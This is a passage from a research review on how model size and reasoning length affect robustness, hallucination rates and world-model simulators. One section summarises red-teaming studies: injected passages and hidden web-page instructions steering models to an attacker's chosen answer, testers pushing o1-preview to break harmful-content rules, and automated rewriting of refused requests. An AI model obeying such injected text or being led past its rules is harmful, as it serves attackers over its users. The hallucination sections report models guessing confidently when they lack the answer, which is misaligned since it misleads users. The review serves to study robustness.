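Spelling mistakes barely mattered by 70 billion parameters, but negation was still a problem at 405 billion. The figure for each type of change comes from only about 100 problems, so the small differences between the two larger models could be chance. The steep fall from 8 to 70 billion is less likely to be chance, but some of it may reflect greater capability, because a model that solves nearly every problem in both versions will give few answers that differ between them.

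Negation is also a different kind of test, because changing "Tom eats three of the apples" to "Tom eats none of the apples" changes the right answer, so the model has to treat it as a new problem. Otmakhova and colleagues think models fail because they have memorised the original problems. A larger network can memorise more, which would help explain why size had so little effect. Newer reasoning models did better on negated mathematics problems, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9. But on a test of following written instructions, both scored 23 for negation, about the same as models without the extra reasoning.

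Results are similar for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can match passages by meaning. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compared three model families and found that larger models improved about as much on the original texts as on altered ones. Their advantage was clearer when the alteration involved a change of language. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that the success rate of attacks on one set of questions fell from 25.1% to 11.0% as Qwen3 embedding models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Size helped more reliably with surface errors than with paraphrased or reordered queries.

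The strongest sign of a robustness gain beyond capability comes from changing how text is split into tokens, which a reader would never see. A tokenizer splits text in one standard way, but the same letters can often form other valid tokens. "Time" might be a single token or two, "ti" and "me". *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) fed models questions with randomly chosen splits and measured the percentage of accuracy they lost. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and on MLQA, which asks questions about short passages.

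| Qwen3 model | MGSM accuracy | MGSM loss with unusual tokens | MLQA accuracy | MLQA loss with unusual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 44.3% | 21.09% | 47.6% | 14.65% |
| 8 billion | 45.9% | 19.95% | 58.1% | 12.00% |
| 14 billion | 45.3% | 16.21% | 65.3% | 10.84% |

On MGSM, ordinary accuracy hardly changed but the loss fell by almost a quarter, so greater accuracy on that test cannot explain the improvement. However, the three models were not equally capable, since the 14-billion-parameter model scored much higher on MLQA. On two multiple-choice tests, the loss also fell by one or two points between 8 and 14 billion parameters, while ordinary accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. The 4-billion-parameter model's results on those tests are unusable because it often failed to follow the instructions.

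The choice of model family affected robustness to unusual tokens more than moving up one or two sizes did. On MGSM, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 7.9%, less than half as much as the slightly larger Qwen3, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 27.5%.

Two other Qwen3 models also differ in size but perform about equally on ordinary questions. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or misleading material to questions from 11 datasets. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 58.4 and a 30-billion-parameter one averaged 58.8. A random document in the prompt cut the smaller model's score by 23% and the larger model's by 15%. Distractors written to resemble the question cut both scores by at least 40%. However, the models also differ in design, since the larger one uses only about three billion of its parameters for any one token.

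How much size helps a model cope with mistakes in its own reasoning also depends on the kind of mistake. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted different kinds of faulty steps into written reasoning and measured how well models coped. For one kind, robustness rose from about 0.42 in the smallest models to between 0.8 and 0.9 in those with over 500 billion parameters. For superfluous steps, size made almost no difference because even small models ignored them.

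### Longer reasoning under attack

Thinking time is easier to isolate than model size, because researchers can change how long a model reasons without changing what it has learned. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarially training either for the tasks.

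In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage controlled by the attacker, who wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate generally approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions. An ordinary arithmetic mistake would rarely produce the attacker's chosen answer, so the results on the mathematics tasks are less likely than a plain accuracy score to reflect better mathematics.

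Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break rules on harmful content. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little. When the researchers replayed successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning made little difference when a program rewrote harmful requests until the model answered. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the rewritten requests were ambiguous, so an informative answer no longer clearly broke the rules. On their account, the policy did not settle these cases, so the model had not failed to apply it. That is a fair defence of the method, but many real policies on harmful content are also ambiguous, so a company can't assume that longer reasoning will protect it where its own staff would disagree.

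Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, showed that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, but that longer reasoning makes them less robust if an attacker can see the intermediate reasoning.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that longer reasoning reduced the success of image attacks on a vision version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. They propose that thinking time helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, because a model may be unable to follow instructions on unfamiliar inputs. To test this, they compared three related image-and-text models with different amounts of adversarial training. An instruction to disregard misleading text in a picture made the model with the most adversarial training much harder to attack, but it did not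 help the model with none, and the attack succeeded. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning at first, but gained much more after the researchers gave its image-processing component some adversarial training. They also tested models of up to 90 billion parameters and found that size did not explain the pattern.

### Tasks where longer reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One very easy task is to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The prompt also includes irrelevant probabilities or computer code, but the answer is always two.

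With little or no reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect on questions that contained irrelevant mathematics or code. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematics and to about 80% with the code. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant material. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the mathematical version and improved with more reasoning on the code version. But when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, o3 tended to apply the paradox's complicated solution, and it did better when extra irrelevant material made the resemblance less obvious.

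In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades less well. Showing it several example students with their grades largely corrected this, so the model was able to use the right evidence but needed examples to keep relying on it.

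Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning also did little harm on tasks from an earlier competition that collected cases where larger models do worse. The weaknesses that grow with model size are therefore mostly different from those that grow with thinking time, so evidence about one is of little use in predicting the other.

Longer reasoning also helps little when the model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports flat or negative returns on questions that depend on knowledge.

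### Consistent and erratic errors

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a different problem from one that gives a new answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models each question at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other:

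$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

An error-incoherence of 0 means that every error is consistent, and 1 means that all the error comes from variation between attempts.

They tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the multiple-choice test MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, treating longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, with the fastest improvement on the hardest questions. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

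That last result sounds worse than it is. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers A with probability $p$ and otherwise always B. If we measure error by squared distance, giving each option a 1 if chosen and a 0 if not, then

$$\text{error} = 2(1-p), \qquad \text{variance} = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = p$$

If a model goes from answering this question correctly 10% of the time to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 90%, even though its error falls by almost nine tenths. If it then learns to answer correctly every time, the question drops out of the total error, and the errors that remain may be mostly on questions it always gets wrong. Hard questions that a model is starting to get right would therefore raise the overall measure, and easy questions it has mastered would lower it. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern, which can arise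 without larger models becoming less dependable on anything.

Their second experiment is harder to explain this way. They trained transformers that differed mainly in size to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The training loss followed a clear power law. When the networks had to continue from their own earlier steps, bias fell much faster with size than variance did. This means that as size increased, the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently. The task is a toy one, but the result supports the view that scale reduces some kinds of error faster than others.

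Erratic errors were more strongly related to reasoning length than to model size. For a given question, Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts at the median length. Average accuracy was similar in both halves, but answers in the longer half varied considerably more. Software agents showed the same pattern when they took more actions.

Yet asking the models to reason more improved accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts worked better. With OpenAI's o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias did not change. Averaging is useful for questions a model can answer repeatedly, but not for actions an agent cannot undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

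### Why the results conflict

The disagreement comes partly from measuring the effect of longer reasoning in two ways. Researchers can ask a model to reason for longer, or they can compare attempts that happened to run long with ones that happened to be short.

| Task and model | When researchers request more reasoning | When an attempt runs long by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on o1 models | Attack success falls on clear-cut tasks | The longest 5% of attempts usually fail more often than typical ones |
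| Counting with irrelevant mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 | No comparable fall in accuracy | With five distractors, accuracy falls from 70% to 30% |
| Logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy rises, falls and recovers | Accuracy falls |
| Science questions, several models | Accuracy rises, and errors usually become slightly less erratic | Accuracy is similar, but errors are more erratic |

An attempt may run long because the model is already failing to solve the problem, in which case its length is a symptom of the failure and not the cause. This caution also applies to the finding by Lee and colleagues that accuracy in noisy prompts declines as reasoning gets longer. Experiments that request a given amount of reasoning provide better evidence of cause and effect, but the request does not always work. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing a model's effort setting left the length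 of its reasoning on arithmetic almost unchanged, so an experiment that uses such a setting may find no effect because the model did not reason for longer.

This distinction cannot explain Claude Opus 4's errors in counting fruit, which increased even when the researchers requested the extra reasoning. The content of the task seems to matter. In the tests where Zaremba and colleagues found the largest benefit, the instructions specified which text to ignore, and longer reasoning gave the model more chance to apply that rule. Nothing in the counting task marked the distractors as irrelevant, so the model had more chance to use them when it reasoned for longer. The grade predictions fit this account, since they improved when examples showed which information mattered. The results for o3 on the logic puzzles also fit, since requesting more reasoning clearly helped only on the largest grids,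 the only ones without distracting clues.

The studies also tested different models. All the evidence from Zaremba and colleagues comes from OpenAI's o1 series, and in the counting tasks OpenAI's later o3 was less affected by distractors than Claude or DeepSeek-R1. Differences in how the developers train their models could explain part of the conflict, but no experiment has run the same attacks and the same distractor tasks on all of these models.

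Hägele and colleagues found that Qwen3 models' errors on the science questions became more erratic as reasoning got longer. This happened at nearly the same rate in every model size, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly.

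## Hallucination rates across released models

A newer chatbot may give fewer false answers because it gets more questions right or because it declines to answer more often instead of guessing. Scaling can improve accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing largely to tests that reward it. Published hallucination rates weight accuracy and guessing differently, so a model can improve on one measure and get worse on another.

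### Knowing more and guessing less

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, grades each answer in its AA-Omniscience test as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in the four groups, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

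Accuracy measures the model's knowledge. The hallucination rate counts partly correct answers among those the model did not get right. The Index adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose two invented models each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
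| Right | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Declined | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 30 of 60, or 50% | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Wrong share of the answers it gave | 30 of 70, or 43% | 30 of 90, or 33% |
| Omniscience Index | 10 | 30 |

Model B answers more questions correctly than Model A and gives the same number of false answers, yet its hallucination rate is 75%, compared with 50% for Model A. Someone who sees only the answers, not the refusals, would find Model B more trustworthy, because a third of its answers are wrong, compared with 43% of Model A's.

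The totals don't show whether B guesses more readily than A. B may have learned the answers to 20 questions that A declined, with no other change. Or it may have learned the answers to 20 questions that A got wrong and started guessing, wrongly, at 20 that A declined. Distinguishing these cases would require the results for each question.

The three measures are linked. With $h$ for the hallucination rate,

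$$\frac{\text{Index}}{100} = \text{accuracy} - h\,(1-\text{accuracy})$$

For model B this gives 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. Leaderboards often show only two of the three figures for a model, so readers can use the formula to calculate the third.

### Size in the first AA-Omniscience results

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8; "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. Models had no search or other tools, and were instructed in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

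Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the Index. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, although none came close to doing so. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus led the Index with 4.8, despite a lower accuracy of 36%. Its hallucination rate, calculated from the formula, was about 49%.

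Jackson and colleagues compared the results of open-weight models with their parameter counts, which their developers publish. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, beat models of similar or greater size on the Index. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 may have topped the accuracy ranking because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at three trillion parameters.

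If accuracy rises while the hallucination rate stays flat, a model gives fewer false answers. A model with 20% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate gives 48 false answers per hundred questions, while one with 60% accuracy and the same rate gives 24. Scale therefore reduces the number of false answers users see, but these results don't show a gain beyond the extra knowledge.

The hallucination rates don't show that larger models are more reckless, because a strong model's rate depends mostly on hard questions, and the test's filter had already removed many questions that leading models found easy.

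### Earlier reversals and newer models

Larger or newer models have sometimes done worse. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the larger models of the time gave less truthful answers. Learning to predict text can cause this. If most people who write about cracking your knuckles say that it causes arthritis, a model that predicts text better will repeat the claim. In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor o1, but the two were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

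Hallucination rates have moved in different directions among later models from the big developers. The table uses the original version of AA-Omniscience. Its last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

| Earlier and later model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | 39% to 57% | 81% to about 86% | 49 to 37 |
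| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% to 55% | 88% to about 50% | 39 to 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4% to 67.2% | 63.6% to 72.6% | 22 to 24 |

GPT-5.5 gave fewer false answers than GPT-5 because it could answer more questions correctly. It still guessed very often when it didn't have the correct answer, and Artificial Analysis gave it an Index score of only 20, although it had the highest accuracy of any model at the time.

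Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% (DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*). The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was 38 points lower (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Accuracy fell by a point on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so the improvement came from less guessing rather than greater knowledge.

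Newer Claude models, by contrast, answered more often when uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Compared with Fable 5, it gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, so its Index score stayed level. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5's hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, but its overall score on the test was seven points higher than Opus 4.8's.

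OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached an Index of 44 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, one point above Fable 5.1. It was not in the top three for accuracy, where the third-placed model had 65%. If its accuracy was no higher than that, its hallucination rate was at most about 63%, well below GPT-5.5's.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, and renamed the Index the Net Score. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 removes questions that had become too easy, corrects or clarifies others and adds new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

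Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest Net Score, 67, on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Those figures imply about 12 false answers per hundred questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which means at most about four false answers per hundred questions. But it is less accurate than Fable 5.2. It is not in the top three for Net Score, where an accuracy above about 66% would have placed it given its low hallucination rate.

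The 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. On a late leaderboard for the original version, the one-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1%. Tiny models can achieve low rates by declining to answer, so a low rate is not evidence that a model is large.

A large parameter count does not guarantee a low hallucination rate. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that quotes the June 2026 leaderboard, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 94% and GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, at 28%. The post lists Claude Fable 5 at 48%, but Artificial Analysis later published a figure of 63.6%, so small differences between such quoted figures mean little.

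### Wrong subjects and wrong details

A hallucination rate counts an essay about the wrong person the same as an essay about the right person with the wrong birthplace. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang et al., 2026) measures these two errors separately. It picks a random entry from Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and asks a model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

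Robertson and colleagues ran 25 models through ten rounds of 150 questions. An automated checker first compares each answer with a description of the subject. If the answer is about something else, it counts as a wrong-subject error. Otherwise, the checker looks for each of the three details.

On average, 55% of attempted answers from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were about the wrong subject, compared with 12% from the larger proprietary models. Errors of detail fell from about 52% to 27%, which Robertson and colleagues call a modest improvement. About 40% of the stronger models' answers still had exactly one wrong detail. Such an answer may be more dangerous than one about the wrong person, because a reader has less reason to doubt it.

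The comparison probably understates how much the larger models improved on details. The checker examines details only when the model has recognised the subject. Small models recognise mostly famous subjects, while large models also recognise obscure ones, whose details are harder to get right. The checker also counts omitted details as wrong, so some of these errors are omissions rather than inventions. Its decisions matched those of human judges 79% of the time for subjects and 88% of the time for details.

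Two families in the study give a closer view of size, because one developer made both models in each.

| Model | Questions declined | Wrong subject, when it answered | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 38% | 11% | 27% |
| GPT-oss, 20 billion | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-oss, 120 billion | 39% | 23% | 42% |

In both families, knowledge increased with model size, and the larger model misidentified the subject much less often. The larger Llama declined more questions than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-oss declined fewer.

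Models that know about the same amount can also differ in how often they guess. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 each recognised the subject of 38.8% of questions. Llama declined to answer many of the other questions and wrote about the wrong subject in 30% of all its answers, while Gemma hardly ever declined and wrote about the wrong subject in 59%.

### Citations and web search

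Short factual questions are easier to look up than most of what people ask. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation began with one of 950 opening questions, and another model wrote the follow-ups. The prompts required sources for factual claims. A judging system looked up the cited sources, reading the full text where it could, and checked whether each source was correct and supported the claim.

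The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that fail verification or, for programming, the share of answers that contain an invented package, function or similar error. The total includes correct answers, so extra knowledge directly lowers the rate. This rate resembles the measure on which model B does better in the hypothetical example above.

By this measure, larger models hallucinated less in both model families with three sizes. The average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for the standard GPT-5. In the Claude 4.5 family, it was 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest model, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus.

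The two benchmarks rank Haiku and Opus in opposite orders.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 16% | 43% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 26% | 58% |
| Wrong share of its right and wrong answers on AA-Omniscience | 58% | 43% |
| HalluHard hallucination rate | 79.5% | 60.0% |

The third row applies a measure like HalluHard's to the AA-Omniscience answers, and Opus does better. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from the formula. Opus answers far more questions, and a greater share of its answers are right, but when it lacks the right answer it is less likely to say so. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ravichander and colleagues that found something similar. Larger models generally hallucinated less on tasks that call for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks where the right response is to refuse.

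Web search made a bigger difference than moving from the smallest Claude to the largest.

| | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

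Search helped most on research and medical questions. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases with search, and Opus did slightly worse on coding. Search is part of the software around a model, so none of this improvement counts as scaling.

With search, models were better at finding real sources than at representing them correctly. On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, 51.6% of claims were still unsupported with search. One reason is that many papers are PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model may cite the right paper but invent its contents.

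Reasoning lowered the hallucination rate of some models but not others. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little reasoning, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong.

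A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues helps explain why extra knowledge doesn't stop models from guessing. They asked models 350 short questions, some about paintings and papers that don't exist and others about real but obscure ones. Models declined to answer more readily when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure painting leaves enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, but too little to make the guess correct. If so, a larger model may know the answers to many questions that a smaller one guesses at, but may also start guessing about things that the smaller one would recognise as unfamiliar.

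### What comparing released models cannot show

Most leading developers keep the size of their models secret. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from Artificial Analysis, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed a parameter count, so outsiders cannot plot the model's hallucination rate against its size. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have published sizes, but different companies trained them on different data and with different post-training. The gap between their hallucination rates, 94% and 28%, could come from size, data or post-training.

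A single leaderboard entry may include answers from more than one model. Anthropic's safeguards route some requests to an older model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. Effort settings also differ between entries, as Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is for its medium setting, while Fable 5.2's best scores are for its maximum.

Comparisons within a model family remove some of these problems, and they consistently show that larger models have more factual knowledge and misidentify the subject less often. But developers rarely publish enough detail to show that every size received the same post-training.

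A cleaner test would start with base models of several sizes trained on the same text, like the Pythia family, and give them all the same post-training. It would also compare their answers question by question, because otherwise a higher hallucination rate in a larger model could mean only that it had learned the answers to questions a smaller one declined.

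## World models that simulate environments

To avoid risking real equipment, engineers want to train robots and test plans in simulators that respond to a robot's or player's actions. A plan that works only because the simulation included an event that wouldn't really happen will fail on a real robot, so a long simulation has to stay accurate, not just look convincing.

### How a simulator predicts the next frame

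Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, built a simulator of *Bleeding Edge*, a video game for two teams of four. It works in three steps:

1. A tokenizer, which is a separate network, turns each frame into 256 tokens. Each token is one of 4,096 codes and roughly stands for the colour and texture of one patch of the picture.
2. The player's button presses and joystick positions at that moment become another 16 tokens.
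3. A transformer reads the tokens of recent frames and actions and predicts those of the next frame, one at a time. The tokenizer then turns them back into a picture.

The system adds the predicted frame and the player's next action to the input and predicts again. The model runs at ten frames a second, so a ten-second video takes about 25,600 image tokens. It handles ten frames at once, so after about a second all the frames it works from are predicted ones.

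Many newer simulators represent frames with continuous numbers instead of discrete codes and produce each frame by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. They too use the frames they generate as input for later ones.

### Loss and long simulations

Pearce and colleagues had 8.6 years of recorded play, enough to train without much repetition. Loss fell along a power law, as it does for language models. With 256 tokens per frame, the best number of parameters grew with compute to the power 0.49, close to the Chinchilla result. At that rate, a developer with ten times the compute would use about three times the parameters and three times the data. With a tokenizer that used 540 tokens per frame, the exponent was 0.62, which favours larger networks, so developers can't assume that the best ratio of parameters to data for one simulator suits another.

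The laws also closely predicted the loss of an 894-million-parameter model trained with about ten times the compute used to fit the curves.

Pearce and colleagues then checked whether a lower loss meant better videos. They generated 1,024 ten-second videos from each of many saved versions of their models and compared them with the real recordings. Loss correlated with two standard measures of visual difference, at 0.77 and 0.83. This is good evidence that scaling improves short simulations. But the comparison included models at early stages of training, which would raise the correlations, and both measures are based on visual resemblance, so a video can score well even if it shows a shot hitting when it should have missed.

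The loss can also improve without much change in how errors grow, because the model learns from real frames but then has to work from its own. Suppose each new frame adds an error of $\delta$ and multiplies the error already present by $a$:

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + \delta$$

| Effect on existing error | $a$ | Error after 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| The model partly corrects it | 0.95 | $20\,\delta$ |
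| The error carries over unchanged | 1.00 | $100\,\delta$ |
| The model amplifies it | 1.05 | $2{,}610\,\delta$ |

Real errors are less regular than this, but the loss on real frames measures only $\delta$. Two simulators with the same loss could have errors that differ more than a hundredfold after 100 frames. Halving $\delta$ halves the final error in every row, which is a capability gain, while a robustness gain would be a lower $a$. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also argues that lower one-step loss is not enough, and that errors must stay bounded over the full length of a plan.

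*μ0* (2026) allows a rough check. It trained three sizes of a model that predicts motion as traces in three-dimensional space, using the same data for each, and measured their prediction error over different horizons.

| Parameters | Error at horizon 8 | Horizon 16 | Horizon 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 million | 0.143 | 0.205 | 0.240 |
| 568 million | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.227 |
| 2.59 billion | 0.127 | 0.187 | 0.223 |

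The largest model was the most accurate at every horizon, but its error grew almost as much as the smallest model's between horizons 8 and 32 (0.096 versus 0.097). Similarly, larger language models improved in parallel on familiar and unfamiliar text.

Better prediction doesn't always improve planning. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), larger models and more data generally improved predictions on natural videos. When a robot used the models to plan, longer training helped significantly, but model size mattered mainly for one of two designs, and there was no clear trend with more data.

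### Hallucination and gaps in the data

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) attributes simulators' errors to missing training data. Hansen and Wang assembled MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. Every frame is paired with the action taken, and the original environments are available, so researchers can compare a simulator's output with what should have happened. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter simulator on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

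They distinguish three kinds of hallucination and propose a warning signal for each.

| Kind | Where it arises | Example | Warning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The tokenizer | An unfamiliar maze comes out with the walls of a maze from the training data | The predicted frame changes when the tokenizer decodes and re-encodes it |
| Action-marginalized | The network that predicts the next frame | The same future follows whatever the player does | The prediction keeps shifting in the later steps of noise removal |
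| Scene-diverging | Repeated prediction | In Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a point | Predictions from different random starting noise disagree |

None of the three signals requires knowing the right answer, so a robot could check them while running. Fast-moving scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each adjusted signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with simulation quality. Since all three tracked the same overall error, they are more useful for detecting that something is wrong than for identifying which stage failed.

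Hallucinations were most common in situations with little training data, especially at the edges of what the model had seen. The 20 largest tasks made up 26% of the frames in the dataset, and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training while sampling every task equally often, and simulation quality rose by 0.88 decibels, equivalent to about 18% less squared pixel error. Some of this gain could come from the extra training. A version with the same number of extra steps, but with equal sampling only for the tokenizer, gained 0.42 decibels, so equal sampling for the prediction network accounts for roughly half the improvement.

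Rebalancing did not improve simulation quality on the ten unseen tasks, where the predicted videos were much worse than a frozen copy of the last frame. The researchers collected 50 new runs per task, choosing actions for which the model predicted it would hallucinate. After retraining on this data, the model produced videos that beat the frozen frame by 3.0 decibels. The researchers also used the model to plan and scored the results from 0 to 1.

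| Data added for the unseen tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None, after equal sampling | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the hallucination signal | 0.325 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| An expert controller | 0.362 |

Random actions made the videos far more accurate but did not improve planning. Planning got slightly worse, though this may be chance because there were only three attempts per task.

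Hansen and Wang present their findings as an alternative to the idea that larger networks and more compute will solve hallucination. They couldn't test that idea because they trained models of only one size. A billion-parameter model might hallucinate less in the same sparsely covered situations, and they acknowledge they don't know whether their results hold at that scale.

Their comparison of tokenizers gives some indirect evidence. On the unseen tasks, their own 102-million-parameter tokenizer reconstructed frames very poorly, at 17 decibels, while an off-the-shelf tokenizer with 84 million parameters reached 32 decibels. The off-the-shelf tokenizer was trained on a vastly larger dataset, which explains its advantage better than network size does. This is evidence against adding parameters without broadening the training data, but not against scaling data and parameters together, because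 more data usually brings more variety.

### What a simulator learns about physics

Researchers need full control over a model's training data to separate the effect of its amount from the effect of its coverage. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models on videos of simple shapes that obey known laws of motion. In one task, a ball moves at a constant speed, and the models had to generate the rest of the video from its first three frames.

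When the ball's speed and size were within the range used in training, more data and larger networks reduced the error in its speed from 0.022 to 0.012. This was nearly perfect, since the measuring method alone produces an error of 0.010. When the speed or size was outside that range, the best-trained model's error was 0.427. Neither a hundred times more data nor a larger, 456-million-parameter model made a consistent difference.

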